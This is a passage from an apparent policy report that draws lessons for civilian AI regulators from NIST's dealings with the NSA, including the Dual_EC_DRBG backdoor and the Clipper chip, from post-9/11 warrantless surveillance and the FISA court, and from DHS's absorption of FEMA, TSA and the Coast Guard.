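In March 1989 the heads of NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how they would carry out the act. NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, described it in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) as a structure for discussing conflicts between national security and ordinary civilian data. But Socolar (1989), speaking for Congress's auditors in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, told a House subcommittee that NIST appeared to have given the NSA more than the consultative role set out in the act.

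The memorandum set up a working group with three members from each agency. The group would review security techniques "to be developed" for sensitive information before the public heard of them, and check that they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and it could then go to the President through the National Security Council. NIST could not proceed until the dispute was resolved. Under the act, a president who wanted to stop a standard had to do so openly, after the commerce secretary had issued it, but the memorandum let the NSA hold one up in private, possibly for months, without asking the President.

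NIST replied that the clause covered only proposed research projects and gave the working group no power over finished standards. Socolar answered that even under this reading, the NSA could seriously delay work that NIST thought necessary. NIST had also agreed to ask for the NSA's help on all matters involving cryptographic algorithms. Socolar conceded that the memorandum did not legally bind the commerce secretary and that NIST might still assert itself.

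The heads of NIST and the NSA did much to convert NIST without a vote in Congress, although a statute is supposed to make such quiet conversion hard. NIST probably signed the memorandum because it was weak in cryptography and would have needed the NSA's help anyway. The memorandum that replaced it in 2010 kept the joint review before publication, but the clause that Felten compared with the old one no longer included the appeal or the freeze.

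### The Clipper chip

EPIC attributes two unpopular standards of the early 1990s to the joint working group. One was for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. Companies had wanted a method that would also let strangers exchange encryption keys over a network, but NIST proposed an NSA design that could only sign messages. Nearly all companies used a rival method, RSA, which did both. Lipner, who worked for a vendor at the time, recalls suspicions that the government wanted to slow the spread of encryption.

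The other was the Clipper chip. AT&T had been about to sell a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES. It switched to a version containing a government-designed chip with an 80-bit key, which allows almost 17 million times as many keys as DES. Each chip had a master key, which the government split between two agencies, one of them NIST. With a court order, investigators could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls. The encryption algorithm, Skipjack, was classified, so NIST published a standard that left out the main component.

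In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption while blocking government access. Every encrypted call carried a field that let investigators recover the key, and the receiving chip checked this field with a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and investigators could not recover the key from it. Clipper was already losing on political grounds, because much of industry and some members of Congress opposed it and few customers wanted a telephone to which the government held a key. The NSA's expertise gave NIST a design but no way to make private buyers trust it.

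### An open competition

By the mid-1990s DES needed replacing. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers from any country to submit designs for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and to publish their reasoning. It accepted fifteen entries, held public conferences on them, and narrowed the field to five. In 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and issued the standard in 2001.

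The competition reduced the expertise NIST needed. Each team had a strong incentive to find flaws in its rivals' designs, and everyone could read the attacks. NIST had to be able to follow the published arguments and choose fairly, which takes far fewer people than inventing a cipher and checking it in secret. The NSA could still comment, but NIST did not have to rely on an assurance that nobody outside the agency could examine. An open contest can't rule out a weakness that only the NSA understands, but it would be very hard to get a deliberate one through when a foreign team wrote the algorithm and hundreds of specialists attacked it.

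Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, called AES "perhaps the jewel" among NIST's standards in his report for VCAT. The NSA later approved AES for classified information too.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG could be predicted

Computers use random-number generators to make encryption keys. An attacker who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys, however good the cipher is. In 2006 NIST approved four generators, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG, which used elliptic curves.

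For this purpose, an elliptic curve is a large set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding s copies of a point Q together gives a point written sQ. Computing sQ is quick, but finding s from Q and sQ is, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible on a well-chosen curve.

Dual_EC_DRBG has two fixed, public points, P and Q, and a secret number s, its current state. In each round, it does two things:

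1. It computes sQ and releases most of that point's horizontal coordinate as its random output.
2. It computes sP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the new s.

Suppose an eavesdropper knows a number d such that P = dQ. She reconstructs the point sQ from the generator's output and multiplies it by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, this gives her the generator's next state, and she can then compute every later output.

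The same trick works with ordinary numbers. Let Q be 7 and P be 35, so that d is 5. If s is 4, the output is 4 × 7 = 28 and the next state is 4 × 35 = 140. The eavesdropper multiplies 28 by 5 and also gets 140. With ordinary numbers anybody could find d by dividing 35 by 7, but nobody knows a practical way to do the equivalent on the curve. Whoever chooses the points can still know d, because they can pick it first and construct the points to match.

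The generator discarded 16 of the 256 bits in each coordinate. This gave little protection, since 16 missing bits leave only 65,536 possibilities, and the eavesdropper could check each against the next output. Discarding so few bits also made the output slightly biased, as researchers showed in 2006. Discarding more would have removed the bias and, as a side effect, made the trapdoor impractical. With 128 bits discarded, for example, the eavesdropper would have faced 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Felten writes that the NSA told NIST the fix was unnecessary and NIST accepted this.

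### What NIST knew, and what it did in 2013

NIST had plenty of warning that the generator might not be safe. It had worked on the generator with the NSA in an industry standards committee, whose members knew by 2005 that whoever chose the points P and Q could have built in a trapdoor. In October 2004, NIST staff had asked a contractor where the points came from, and the contractor replied that the NSA had said not to discuss it. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the problem at a major conference in August 2007. When press criticism followed, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

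NIST had let users generate their own points, but a product still had to include the NSA's points to get government certification. NIST staff told the VCAT reviewers that the Defense Department was already using the algorithm and that they had thought a trapdoor unlikely. They now believed they should have asked whether to standardise anything that could contain one. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves when it made these decisions, and its cryptographers spent their limited time on the other generators, whose mathematics they understood better.

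In September 2013 newspapers published claims based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* summarises the claims that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG and possibly to weaken other standards. One leaked document described a programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and to influence standards. Nobody has published d, the secret number needed to use such a backdoor, so there is no mathematical proof that the NSA kept it. Felten thought a trapdoor highly likely and Rivest thought it almost certain, but Lipner saw no clear sign of a deliberate attempt to weaken the algorithm.

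Within days, NIST issued a bulletin advising people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. It removed the algorithm from its draft guidance in April 2014 and published the final revision in 2015. NIST had caused the crisis itself, but it could deal with the immediate problem quickly because it had the authority to withdraw its own recommendation and had three other generators to recommend. Repairing the damage took longer. More than 50 certified cryptographic modules had included the algorithm, and some versions of a commercial library called BSAFE used it by default. Suspicion also spread to NIST's other standards, especially a set of elliptic curves that the NSA had generated and NIST recommended for signatures.

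### The 2014 review

NIST's director asked VCAT to examine how the agency developed standards, and the committee recruited seven outside experts, who had only a few weeks. When they began, the NSA was still vetting its correspondence with NIST for release, and several experts wrote their reports without seeing the original documents. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, concluded that NIST had been negligent, but he could not tell whether it had been complicit.

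VCAT adopted its recommendations unanimously in July 2014. It wanted NIST to document its decisions openly, use competitions where appropriate, and hire more technical staff. NIST could keep asking the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it "when warranted". VCAT also asked NIST's leaders to review the requirement to deal with the NSA and seek changes where it hindered NIST. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) presented this as a call for independence, though the committee did not ask NIST to break with the NSA.

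The individual experts went further. Rivest suggested that NIST, which had only a handful of cryptographers, have a team of about 40. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA which existing standards would be unacceptable if everyone knew what the NSA knew, and to replace any suspect ones. Preneel thought the law should ideally stop requiring NIST to coordinate with the NSA, and that until then every NSA comment should be public. Ellen Richey, Visa's chief risk officer, proposed treating the NSA like any adviser with a conflict of interest by recording its contributions and getting a second opinion on them.

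NIST had good reason to listen to the NSA, which had improved the S-boxes in DES and corrected a flaw in an early standard for hashing, which gives a file a short digital fingerprint. If NIST had refused advice from the agency with the most cryptographers, it might have produced weaker standards. But somebody who can't check the advice may not be able to tell good advice from sabotage. NIST accepted on trust both the unexplained changes the NSA offered in the 1970s, which helped, and the unexplained constants it offered thirty years later, which probably did harm.

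NIST told the reviewers that it had begun requiring standards to acknowledge all of the NSA's contributions. In its response, NIST (2015) reported changes to its procedures and investments, and in 2016 it published a final account of how it develops cryptographic standards. The legal relationship changed less. Congress kept the provisions of a 2002 law that, as NIST explained when VCAT's report came out, gave NIST the task of setting standards for federal systems outside national security and also directed it to consult agencies such as the NSA.

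### Post-quantum standards

NIST applied these lessons in its next large project. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, although it would affect ciphers like AES much less. In 2016 NIST asked cryptographers worldwide for replacements for the vulnerable methods. It ran the process much like the AES competition, with published designs, several rounds of public attack, and a mailing list, *pqc-forum*, where NIST staff and outsiders still argue over details.

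The attacks eliminated some strong candidates. In 2022 one researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist for signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later two others broke SIKE, a key-exchange method that had reached the fourth round, in about an hour on a single processor core. A small staff working in private with one adviser could easily have missed either attack.

NIST finalised its first three post-quantum standards in 2024. In March 2025 it chose a second key-exchange method, HQC, which rests on different mathematics from the first (Hay, 2026, *NIST Changed the PQC Landscape Again*). Rivest had asked for this kind of backup in 2014, in case somebody broke an approved method. In May 2026 NIST advanced nine more signature schemes to a third round, which it expects to last about two years.

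This openness takes time. AES took almost five years from the first announcement to the final standard, and the first post-quantum standards took about eight. An agency can rely on outside experts this way when it starts long before the danger arrives. If it must judge an unfamiliar technology within a week, it will have to use experts it already employs or borrow some from another organization.

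By 2026 the NSA also depended on NIST for some of its own standards. The NSA sets the rules for encryption on classified and military systems, and Stern (2026) listed the algorithms it now specifies in slides for a cryptology conference that March. They include AES and two of the post-quantum standards, each with a reference to the NIST document that defines it. NIST's cryptographers gave their own presentation at the same event. The two agencies still work closely together, but the NSA now bases its requirements on algorithms that outsiders designed and tried to break in public.

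The suspicion persists. In October 2025, Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Alleges NSA Is Pushing an End to Backup Algorithms* reported a complaint by Daniel Bernstein, a prominent cryptographer and long-standing critic of the NSA. Many systems now use hybrid encryption, which combines a post-quantum method with an older one so that an attacker has to break both. Bernstein alleges that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, want standards bodies to endorse dropping the older layer, and that the NSA can use military spending to bring this about. In its published guidance, the NSA says it doesn't require hybrids because it is confident in the new algorithms alone and considers the extra layer a source of complexity.

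His allegation is unproven, but it concerns a kind of influence that NIST's competitions don't address. NIST permits hybrids without requiring them, so the companies that make the products largely decide whether to use them. Those that sell to the Pentagon have a commercial reason to build what the NSA specifies.

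## Surveillance after 9/11: a court that was in place and was bypassed

NIST could not check the NSA's advice because it had too few cryptographers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had much stronger formal powers. Under a 1978 law, the NSA needed the court's approval to wiretap inside the United States for foreign intelligence, and officials who did so without it risked prison. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush told the NSA to wiretap without the court's approval. A court can't direct the response to an emergency, so it is an imperfect stand-in for an AI regulator. But this court could block wiretaps, and defying it was a crime, which gave it far more power than a testing centre like CAISI has.

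### Why Congress created the court

In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. It found that telegraph companies had been giving the NSA and its predecessors copies of millions of international telegrams without warrants since 1945. Towards the end of the program, NSA analysts were picking out about 150,000 messages a month to read. The NSA also kept watch lists of Americans, including opponents of the Vietnam War, and the FBI had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms. Presidents since Franklin Roosevelt had claimed a constitutional power to wiretap for national security without asking a judge.

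Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which created a court of seven federal judges (now eleven). The chief justice selects the judges, who sit in secret and normally hear only the government's side. To get a surveillance order, officials had to show probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or an agent of one, a category that includes spies and members of international terrorist groups. The court hardly ever refused their applications.

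Congress made FISA and the ordinary criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance. Anyone who knowingly wiretapped outside them under official authority faced up to five years in prison. The House had preferred "exclusive statutory means", which would have left a president more room to rely on the Constitution. The two chambers agreed to drop "statutory" but conceded that the Supreme Court might decide otherwise.

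The act also let the attorney general authorise a wiretap immediately in an emergency, if he was satisfied that the facts would support an ordinary order. He then had to apply to the court within 24 hours, a deadline Congress extended to 72 hours in December 2001. After a declaration of war, the president could wiretap for fifteen days without a court order, which would give Congress time to consider changing the law.

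### The programme that began in October 2001

The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by inspectors general from five agencies, describes how the programme began. Soon after the attacks, the CIA's director, George Tenet, asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, on behalf of the White House whether the NSA could do more. Hayden said it could not under its existing powers. He then worked out what would be useful and technically feasible with greater powers, and this became the basis of the programme. Bush signed the first authorisation in October 2001 and renewed it roughly every 45 days.

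The NSA began intercepting international calls and emails without a court order when it had a reasonable basis to conclude that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. The 2009 report called everything else in the programme "Other Intelligence Activities" and gave almost no details. In April 2015, after the New York Times sued, the government released a redacted version of the full report (PBS, *U.S. releases 6-year-old NSA surveillance report*, 2015). Gant News reported that the programme had included bulk data on Americans' calls and emails. This was mostly metadata (records of who contacted whom and when).

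The legal theory came from John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. He wrote his first opinion on the programme itself on 2 November, after it had begun. He argued that FISA offered the president a "safe harbor" but could not restrict his constitutional power to protect the country. He described FISA as purporting to be the "exclusive statutory means", the wording Congress had rejected. He also thought the searches complied with the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches because no interest outweighed national security.

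Yoo left out FISA's fifteen-day wartime clause, which suggests that Congress meant the act to apply in war. He also left out the leading case on the subject, a 1952 ruling that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. In that case Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Yoo's conclusion did have some support, since the appeals court for FISA cases said in passing in November 2002 that the act could not encroach on the president's constitutional powers. But Yoo had not dealt with the best arguments against him, and nobody in his office was in a position to point this out.

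The White House decided who could know about the programme. Yoo's supervisor was not told, and Attorney General John Ashcroft learned of it on the day he approved it. Hayden briefed four members of Congress on 25 October 2001. The NSA's inspector general was not told until August 2002, according to emptywheel's *Stellar Wind and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports*.

The court learned of the programme partly by accident. James Baker, the Justice Department's senior intelligence lawyer, noticed unexplained language in an ordinary FISA application, realised something was going on, and insisted on telling the presiding judge, Royce Lamberth. From January 2002 until January 2006, Lamberth and then his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, were the only judges on the court who knew. They could not keep copies of the department's legal reasoning, International Business Times reported. They also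 had no case to decide, because the court rules on applications and the government was not submitting any for the programme.

Secrecy also made the programme less useful. The inspectors general found that too few working-level CIA analysts had access, and that FBI agents received leads without enough detail to know which to pursue. The FBI reviewed leads from 2001 to 2004 and judged that 1.2 per cent had made a significant contribution. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the programme had been valuable in some investigations but had generally played a limited role. Hayden disagreed, saying the programme would almost certainly have identified two of the hijackers before the attacks.

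### Was the court too slow?

Senior intelligence officials told the CIA's inspector general that FISA was too cumbersome for the threat they faced. Applications required a lot of paperwork and needed approval from the CIA director and the attorney general. Officials also complained that the court did not always rule in time.

The emergency provision seems to answer this complaint, since the attorney general could start a wiretap before going to court. The court could also move quickly. Lamberth recalled approving wiretaps by telephone on the day of the attacks while stuck in traffic near the Pentagon. In July 2002 Baker told a Senate committee that the longer 72-hour limit was helping the government respond quickly to terrorist threats.

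When the programme became public, the administration correctly replied that FISA's emergency provision didn't let the NSA start listening and collect the evidence afterwards. The attorney general needed enough evidence for an ordinary order before he authorised anything, so lawyers had to do much of the work first, which was a burden for an agency following hundreds of telephone numbers. The obstacle was therefore largely how much evidence FISA required and who had to assess it. Under the programme, NSA staff could choose a target themselves on weaker evidence. Hayden acknowledged in January 2006 that the programme's trigger was "quicker and a bit softer" than FISA's.

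The need for speed explains the bulk collection of call records even less well. The attorney general could authorize an emergency wiretap only with evidence about a particular target. The NSA had no such evidence about nearly all of the millions of people whose records it collected, and another day or week would not have produced any, so officials needed either a different law or a very different reading of the existing one.

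Even a good argument about speed would have weakened with time. Every renewal rested on a declaration that an extraordinary emergency still existed, supported by a threat assessment from the CIA or a counterterrorism centre. Staff at the centre called these assessments the "scary memos". A senior White House official originally provided the last paragraph of the CIA version, which stated that terrorists had the ability and intention to attack again. No CIA director refused to sign. After a few renewals, the process looks like the routine that the Copenhagen School calls institutionalised securitization, except that the audience was a handful of people with clearances.

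### What officials had ready

Bush could also have asked Congress to change FISA, which Congress was already amending through the USA PATRIOT Act. He signed the act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks. Congress moved that quickly partly because officials and legislators had proposed many of the act's provisions before and had failed to get several of them passed.

| Part of the act | What it allowed | Before the attacks |
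|---|---|---|
| Section 213 | Agents could search a home and notify the occupant later | The Senate passed a similar rule in a drugs bill in 1999, but House members took it out |
| Section 215 | The FBI could get a FISA order for "any tangible things" | In 1998 Congress had allowed orders for the records of transport, hotel, storage and car-rental firms |
| Section 216 | One order could cover the tracing of calls and internet traffic nationwide | Two senators introduced a bill on nationwide orders in February 2000, and the Clinton White House proposed covering the internet that July |
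| Title III | The Treasury gained new powers against money laundering through foreign banks | A House committee approved similar powers in 2000, and Senator Carl Levin introduced a related bill in August 2001 |
| Section 218 | Foreign intelligence had to be only "a significant purpose" of FISA surveillance | Investigators had complained about the old rule, but this wording seems to date from after the attacks |

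These were "ideas lying around" in Friedman's sense, and prosecutors and police had supplied many of them. The banking provisions came from the Treasury and legislators, so civilian bodies also benefited from the opportunity to pass new laws after the attacks.

The NSA also had the idea of contact-chaining before the attacks. In 1999 it asked the Justice Department whether it could trace chains of contacts through communications records that included Americans' numbers, according to a draft history by its inspector general that the Guardian published in 2013. The department's lawyers answered that FISA did not allow it. Two years later the president wanted to know what more the NSA could do, and contact-chaining became part of the programme.

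The administration never put the NSA's proposal in the PATRIOT Act. Alberto Gonzales, Bush's White House counsel in 2001 and later his attorney general, said in December 2005 that members of Congress had advised him that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to amend FISA to permit the programme. If he was right, Congress was unwilling to authorise it at the time, which weakens the argument for acting alone. Congress could refuse the police proposals, and it attached an expiry date to several of them, including section 215, whereas the NSA's proposal needed only the president's signature.

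### March 2004

Yoo left the Justice Department in May 2003. Patrick Philbin took over his work on the programme, and Jack Goldsmith became head of the Office of Legal Counsel that October. They found that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe everything the NSA was doing. They tried to justify the programme under Congress's September 2001 authorisation of military force, but could not justify some of the Other Intelligence Activities that way.

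On 4 March 2004 Ashcroft agreed that there were legal problems. Later that day he went into hospital with severe pancreatitis, and his deputy, James Comey, became acting attorney general. Vice President Dick Cheney warned Comey that thousands of lives were at risk if he did not recertify the programme. Comey refused to recertify it without changes.

On the evening of 10 March, the day before the authorisation expired, Gonzales and the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital room with the renewal in an envelope. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. According to Comey, Ashcroft repeated the legal objections, then pointed at Comey and said that Comey was the attorney general.

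Bush renewed the programme the next morning with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's. In the new authorisation, he explicitly claimed that his powers as commander-in-chief displaced FISA. On 12 March Goldsmith advised Comey that the president's view of the law bound the whole executive branch, and Comey did not order the FBI to stop cooperating. But Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, had all drafted letters of resignation. In his, Mueller cited "the plain language of the FISA statute". Bush met Comey and Mueller that day. On 17 March he decided to change some activities and end others that the Justice Department considered unlawful.

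The lawyers based their objections on the statute, but the statute alone did not stop the president, and the court took no part in the confrontation. Bush gave way when several senior officials were ready to resign together, eight months before an election. The inspectors general do not establish how much political concerns influenced him.

### Back to the court, and then to Congress

Documents released since 2013 show that the main activity in dispute was the bulk collection of internet metadata. The NSA stopped it for only about four months, until Kollar-Kotelly approved it in July 2004 under a part of FISA meant for devices that record the numbers dialled on a telephone line. In May 2006 the court approved the bulk collection of telephone records under section 215. In January 2007, just over a year after the New York Times revealed the interception of calls and emails, the court issued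 orders covering that interception too. Bush let his last authorisation expire on 1 February 2007.

These were very generous readings of the law. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that section 215 had never authorised the bulk telephone records programme, and Congress ended it that year. But the surveillance court could now impose conditions, which no judge had been able to do while the programme ran on the president's authority alone. In 2009 the Justice Department admitted that the NSA had been breaking the rules for searching the telephone records, and for several months Judge Reggie Walton made the NSA seek his approval for each search, except where a life was in danger.

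The January 2007 arrangement did not last. That spring another judge read FISA more strictly, and the administration asked Congress to change the law. Congress passed the temporary Protect America Act in August 2007 and replaced it in July 2008 with the FISA Amendments Act, which created section 702. Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each person. The court reviews the rules for choosing targets and handling the data once a year, but the agencies choose the targets.

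The inspectors general concluded that the 2008 act gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than the part of the programme that Bush had publicly acknowledged. Congress also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help, and again declared FISA the exclusive means of conducting electronic surveillance. In this report's terms, Congress converted the court, which kept its name and judges but, for much foreign surveillance, now supervised a system instead of approving individual wiretaps.

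### Section 702 in 2026

The agencies came to depend on section 702. It covered an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). *One-Page Fact Sheet* (HPSCI Minority, 2026), from Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee, says it contributed to 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing. When Americans write to a target, their messages are collected too, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant. By the FBI's count, its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, a federal judge ruled in February 2025 that some of these searches require a warrant, and the case is on appeal.

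Section 702 has always had an expiry date, and in 2026 it was 20 April. Republican defections defeated five-year and 18-month renewals that month, and Congress passed two short extensions instead (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democratic support collapsed (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up a House bill that would have renewed the law until April 2029. The House rejected another extension on 11 June, and section 702 expired the next day.

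The collection continued under annual certifications that the court had approved on 17 March. The Brennan Center points out that these remain valid for their full year even though the statute has lapsed. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, though he worried that companies might stop complying (Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). Yahoo had resisted orders under the Protect America Act until the court made it comply in 2008. When the certifications expire in March 2027, the agencies will have to return to individual orders for surveillance that FISA covers, unless Congress acts or the government finds another legal basis.

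Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reported that Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA director had asked Congress to renew the law before Democrats took control in January. Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that Congress had not decided by 18 November whether to do so, and that in December some lawmakers feared the defence bill itself would fail.

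### What the court was worth

The court arguably failed. Congress had built it for this kind of decision and given it a veto, an emergency procedure and criminal penalties. Bush bypassed it within a month of the attacks. Most of its judges did not know about the programme for over four years, and the two who did could not stop it. The government intercepted calls and emails without court orders for more than five years. If this was the best protection a statute could offer, a civilian AI regulator with weaker powers should not expect to keep an intelligence agency out in the first months of a crisis.

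On the other reading, FISA left the programme on weak legal ground and eventually brought it back under the law. Gonzales told investigators that the attorney general's signature mattered because the NSA and the private companies involved needed assurance that the programme was legal. They would have needed much less assurance if FISA had not made unauthorised wiretapping a crime. Goldsmith, Comey and Mueller also based their objections largely on the text of the act. Before 1978, the telegram programme had run for thirty years without a comparable revolt. Leaks and a more aggressive press account for some of the difference, but it is hard to see what Goldsmith could have objected to without FISA.

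The second reading seems right about how the programme ended, but it gives the court too much credit. The statute had more effect than the court, because it led government lawyers to refuse to sign off on the programme. They took more than two years to do so, largely because the White House had let only one lawyer in their office see the programme. A different attorney general, or one who was not in hospital that week, might have found a compromise.

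Bringing the surveillance under law also made it permanent. Bush had to sign off on his programme every 45 days, and it had no secure legal basis. Section 702 gave much of the same activity a statutory basis, a budget and legal protection for the companies involved. By late 2026 the statute had lapsed, and the agencies were relying on certifications from the court Bush had bypassed in 2001.

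## Homeland security after 9/11: civilian agencies given a security mission

Bush bypassed the surveillance court but did not change it. Other civilian bodies changed more after the attacks. Congress took airport security away from the aviation regulator and moved many other agencies, including the disaster agency and the Coast Guard, into a new department whose primary purpose was to prevent terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened in 2003 with 22 existing agencies and nearly a quarter of a million employees. Much of the agencies' work changed, but it stayed in a civilian department rather than moving to the Pentagon or the NSA.

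### Four modes of gradual change

Baumgartner and Jones looked for policy change in sudden jumps. Thelen (2009) argues in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies* that slow change can transform an institution just as thoroughly. Her example is the German apprenticeship system, which an authoritarian government set up in 1897 to support independent craftsmen against the labour movement. By the late twentieth century, unions were helping to run it. The most important revisions came between Germany's wars and changes of regime, not during them. Streeck and Thelen, in their *Introduction* to a 2005 essay collection, complain that scholars tend to dismiss such revisions as minor adjustments.

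Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change*, distinguish four modes of change and ask what favours each one.

| Mode | What happens to the rules | Can opponents block change? | Room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Hardly | Little |
| Layering | New rules join the old ones | Yes | Little |
| Drift | The rules stay the same while circumstances change, and nobody updates them | Yes | Much |
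| Conversion | The rules stay the same, but officials use them for a new purpose | Hardly | Much |

The last two columns are based on the idea that people who want change take whichever route their opponents leave open. European conservatives could not dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary private ones alongside them. Japan's governing party benefited from drift when it neglected to redraw electoral districts as voters moved to the cities. Conversion requires rules vague enough to be reinterpreted, and it works best when nobody can stop officials from reinterpreting them.

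A crisis mostly affects the third column, because people who would normally object lose votes or keep quiet. An agency with a broad mandate then becomes easy to convert. One mode can also lead to another. If Congress layers a new task onto an agency without adding money, managers have to take people off the old tasks, and after a few years the agency may have a different purpose in practice. A new name, like those the American and British governments gave their AI safety institutes in 2025, does not show whether this has happened.

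### The FAA loses airport security

At the time of the September 11 attacks, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the rules for airport security, and airlines hired contractors to carry them out. The screeners earned little and seldom stayed long. Congress had told the FAA in 1996 to certify the screening companies, but the agency had not put a final rule into effect by then. Its no-fly list of terrorist suspects had 12 names, while the State Department's watch list had more than 60,000.

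On the day of the attacks, FAA controllers guided some 4,500 aircraft to the ground without an accident, although they were slow to tell the military about the hijackings. The FAA still lost its security role. In October the Senate voted 100 to 0 to have federal employees screen passengers. On 19 November, ten weeks after the attacks, Bush signed a law that gave aviation security to a new Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The FAA kept air traffic control and aircraft safety.

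This was displacement, and the case fits the conditions for it fairly well. The airlines had resisted expensive security rules for years, but they had just accepted a federal rescue package and were in no position to defend their contractors. Some House Republicans wanted to keep private screening and secured a trial of it at five airports.

The FAA had been in charge of passenger screening since the 1970s, and critics could point to many problems in its record. After 9/11 the job went to TSA, another civilian agency, rather than to the military. National Guard soldiers stood at airport checkpoints until the following spring, when civilian employees were replacing them. TSA began inside the Transportation Department and moved to DHS in 2003.

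### FEMA inside the new department

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had already changed direction once before 9/11. President Carter created it in 1979 to handle both disaster relief and civil defence. During the 1980s it put much of its effort into preparing for nuclear war, and it responded badly when Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992. President Clinton put James Lee Witt in charge the next year, and Witt shifted its focus to natural disasters. By 2001 people were calling FEMA a model of good government.

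The Homeland Security Act of 2002 placed FEMA in DHS, but FEMA still had to prepare for every kind of disaster, an approach emergency managers call "all hazards". In 2003, President Bush issued two directives telling DHS to take the same approach when it helped local fire, police and health services. But according to Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), DHS officials did not agree to shift this help away from preventing terrorism until 2005, after the local services complained.

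GAO, Congress's auditing office, reported in July 2005 that DHS had directed most of its grants for these services towards terrorism. This priority came partly from legislation, which required DHS to give terrorism special emphasis. GAO also found that governments need similar abilities to deal with the aftermath of terrorist attacks and natural disasters, and that the two differ mainly in how governments prevent them. A radio that a fire brigade buys in case of a bombing also works in a flood, so the shift in grants probably harmed disaster relief less than the totals suggest.

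The planning was more lopsided. Federal officials wrote 15 national emergency scenarios and used them to work out what governments needed to be able to do. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism and that this skewed the resulting list of capabilities. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. If 12 scenarios call for detecting or treating the effects of a weapon and one calls for evacuating a flooded city, a planner who ranks capabilities by how often they come up will put evacuation near the bottom.

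According to a February 2006 memo for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FEMA had been reorganised three times since 2002 and had lost programmes and staff each time. In July 2005, a month before Hurricane Katrina, DHS Secretary Michael Chertoff announced that FEMA's remaining preparedness work would move to a separate part of the department.

Civilian agencies took on a security mission mostly through conversion. FEMA had a duty to prepare for all hazards, but officials could decide which hazards came first. After September 2001, few people in Washington wanted to argue that floods should take priority.

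### Where the Coast Guard's hours went

The Coast Guard is legally a branch of the armed forces, but it also inspects ships, polices fishing and responds to oil spills. It belonged to the Transportation Department until 2003. Cuéllar (2007) recounts in *Running Aground* that legislators from both parties feared DHS would crowd out this regulatory work, and that a House committee voted to keep the Coast Guard out of the new department. Congress transferred it anyway, but the 2002 act required its functions to continue without significant reduction.

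The Coast Guard records the hours its ships, boats and aircraft spend on each programme. GAO's *Coast Guard Programs* (2004) compares these hours before the attacks with those for the fiscal year that ended in September 2003.

| Programme | Change in hours |
|---|---|
| Security of ports, waterways and coasts | +1,220% |
| Defence readiness | +518% |
| Intercepting migrants | +81% |
| Ice operations | +44% |
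| Navigation aids | −2% |
| Policing foreign fishing vessels | −16% |
| Search and rescue | −22% |
| Domestic fisheries and marine life | −26% |
| Intercepting drugs | −44% |

Coast Guard hours spent on port security rose from about 19,000 to almost 255,000, or from less than 4 per cent of the total to about 34 per cent. Total hours grew from 534,000 to 741,000, partly because the Coast Guard acquired more boats and crew, and this growth covered most of the increase in port security. Hours for all other missions fell from about 515,000 to 486,000, or about 6 per cent. That figure includes large rises in defence and migrant patrols, so it understates the fall in the remaining missions.

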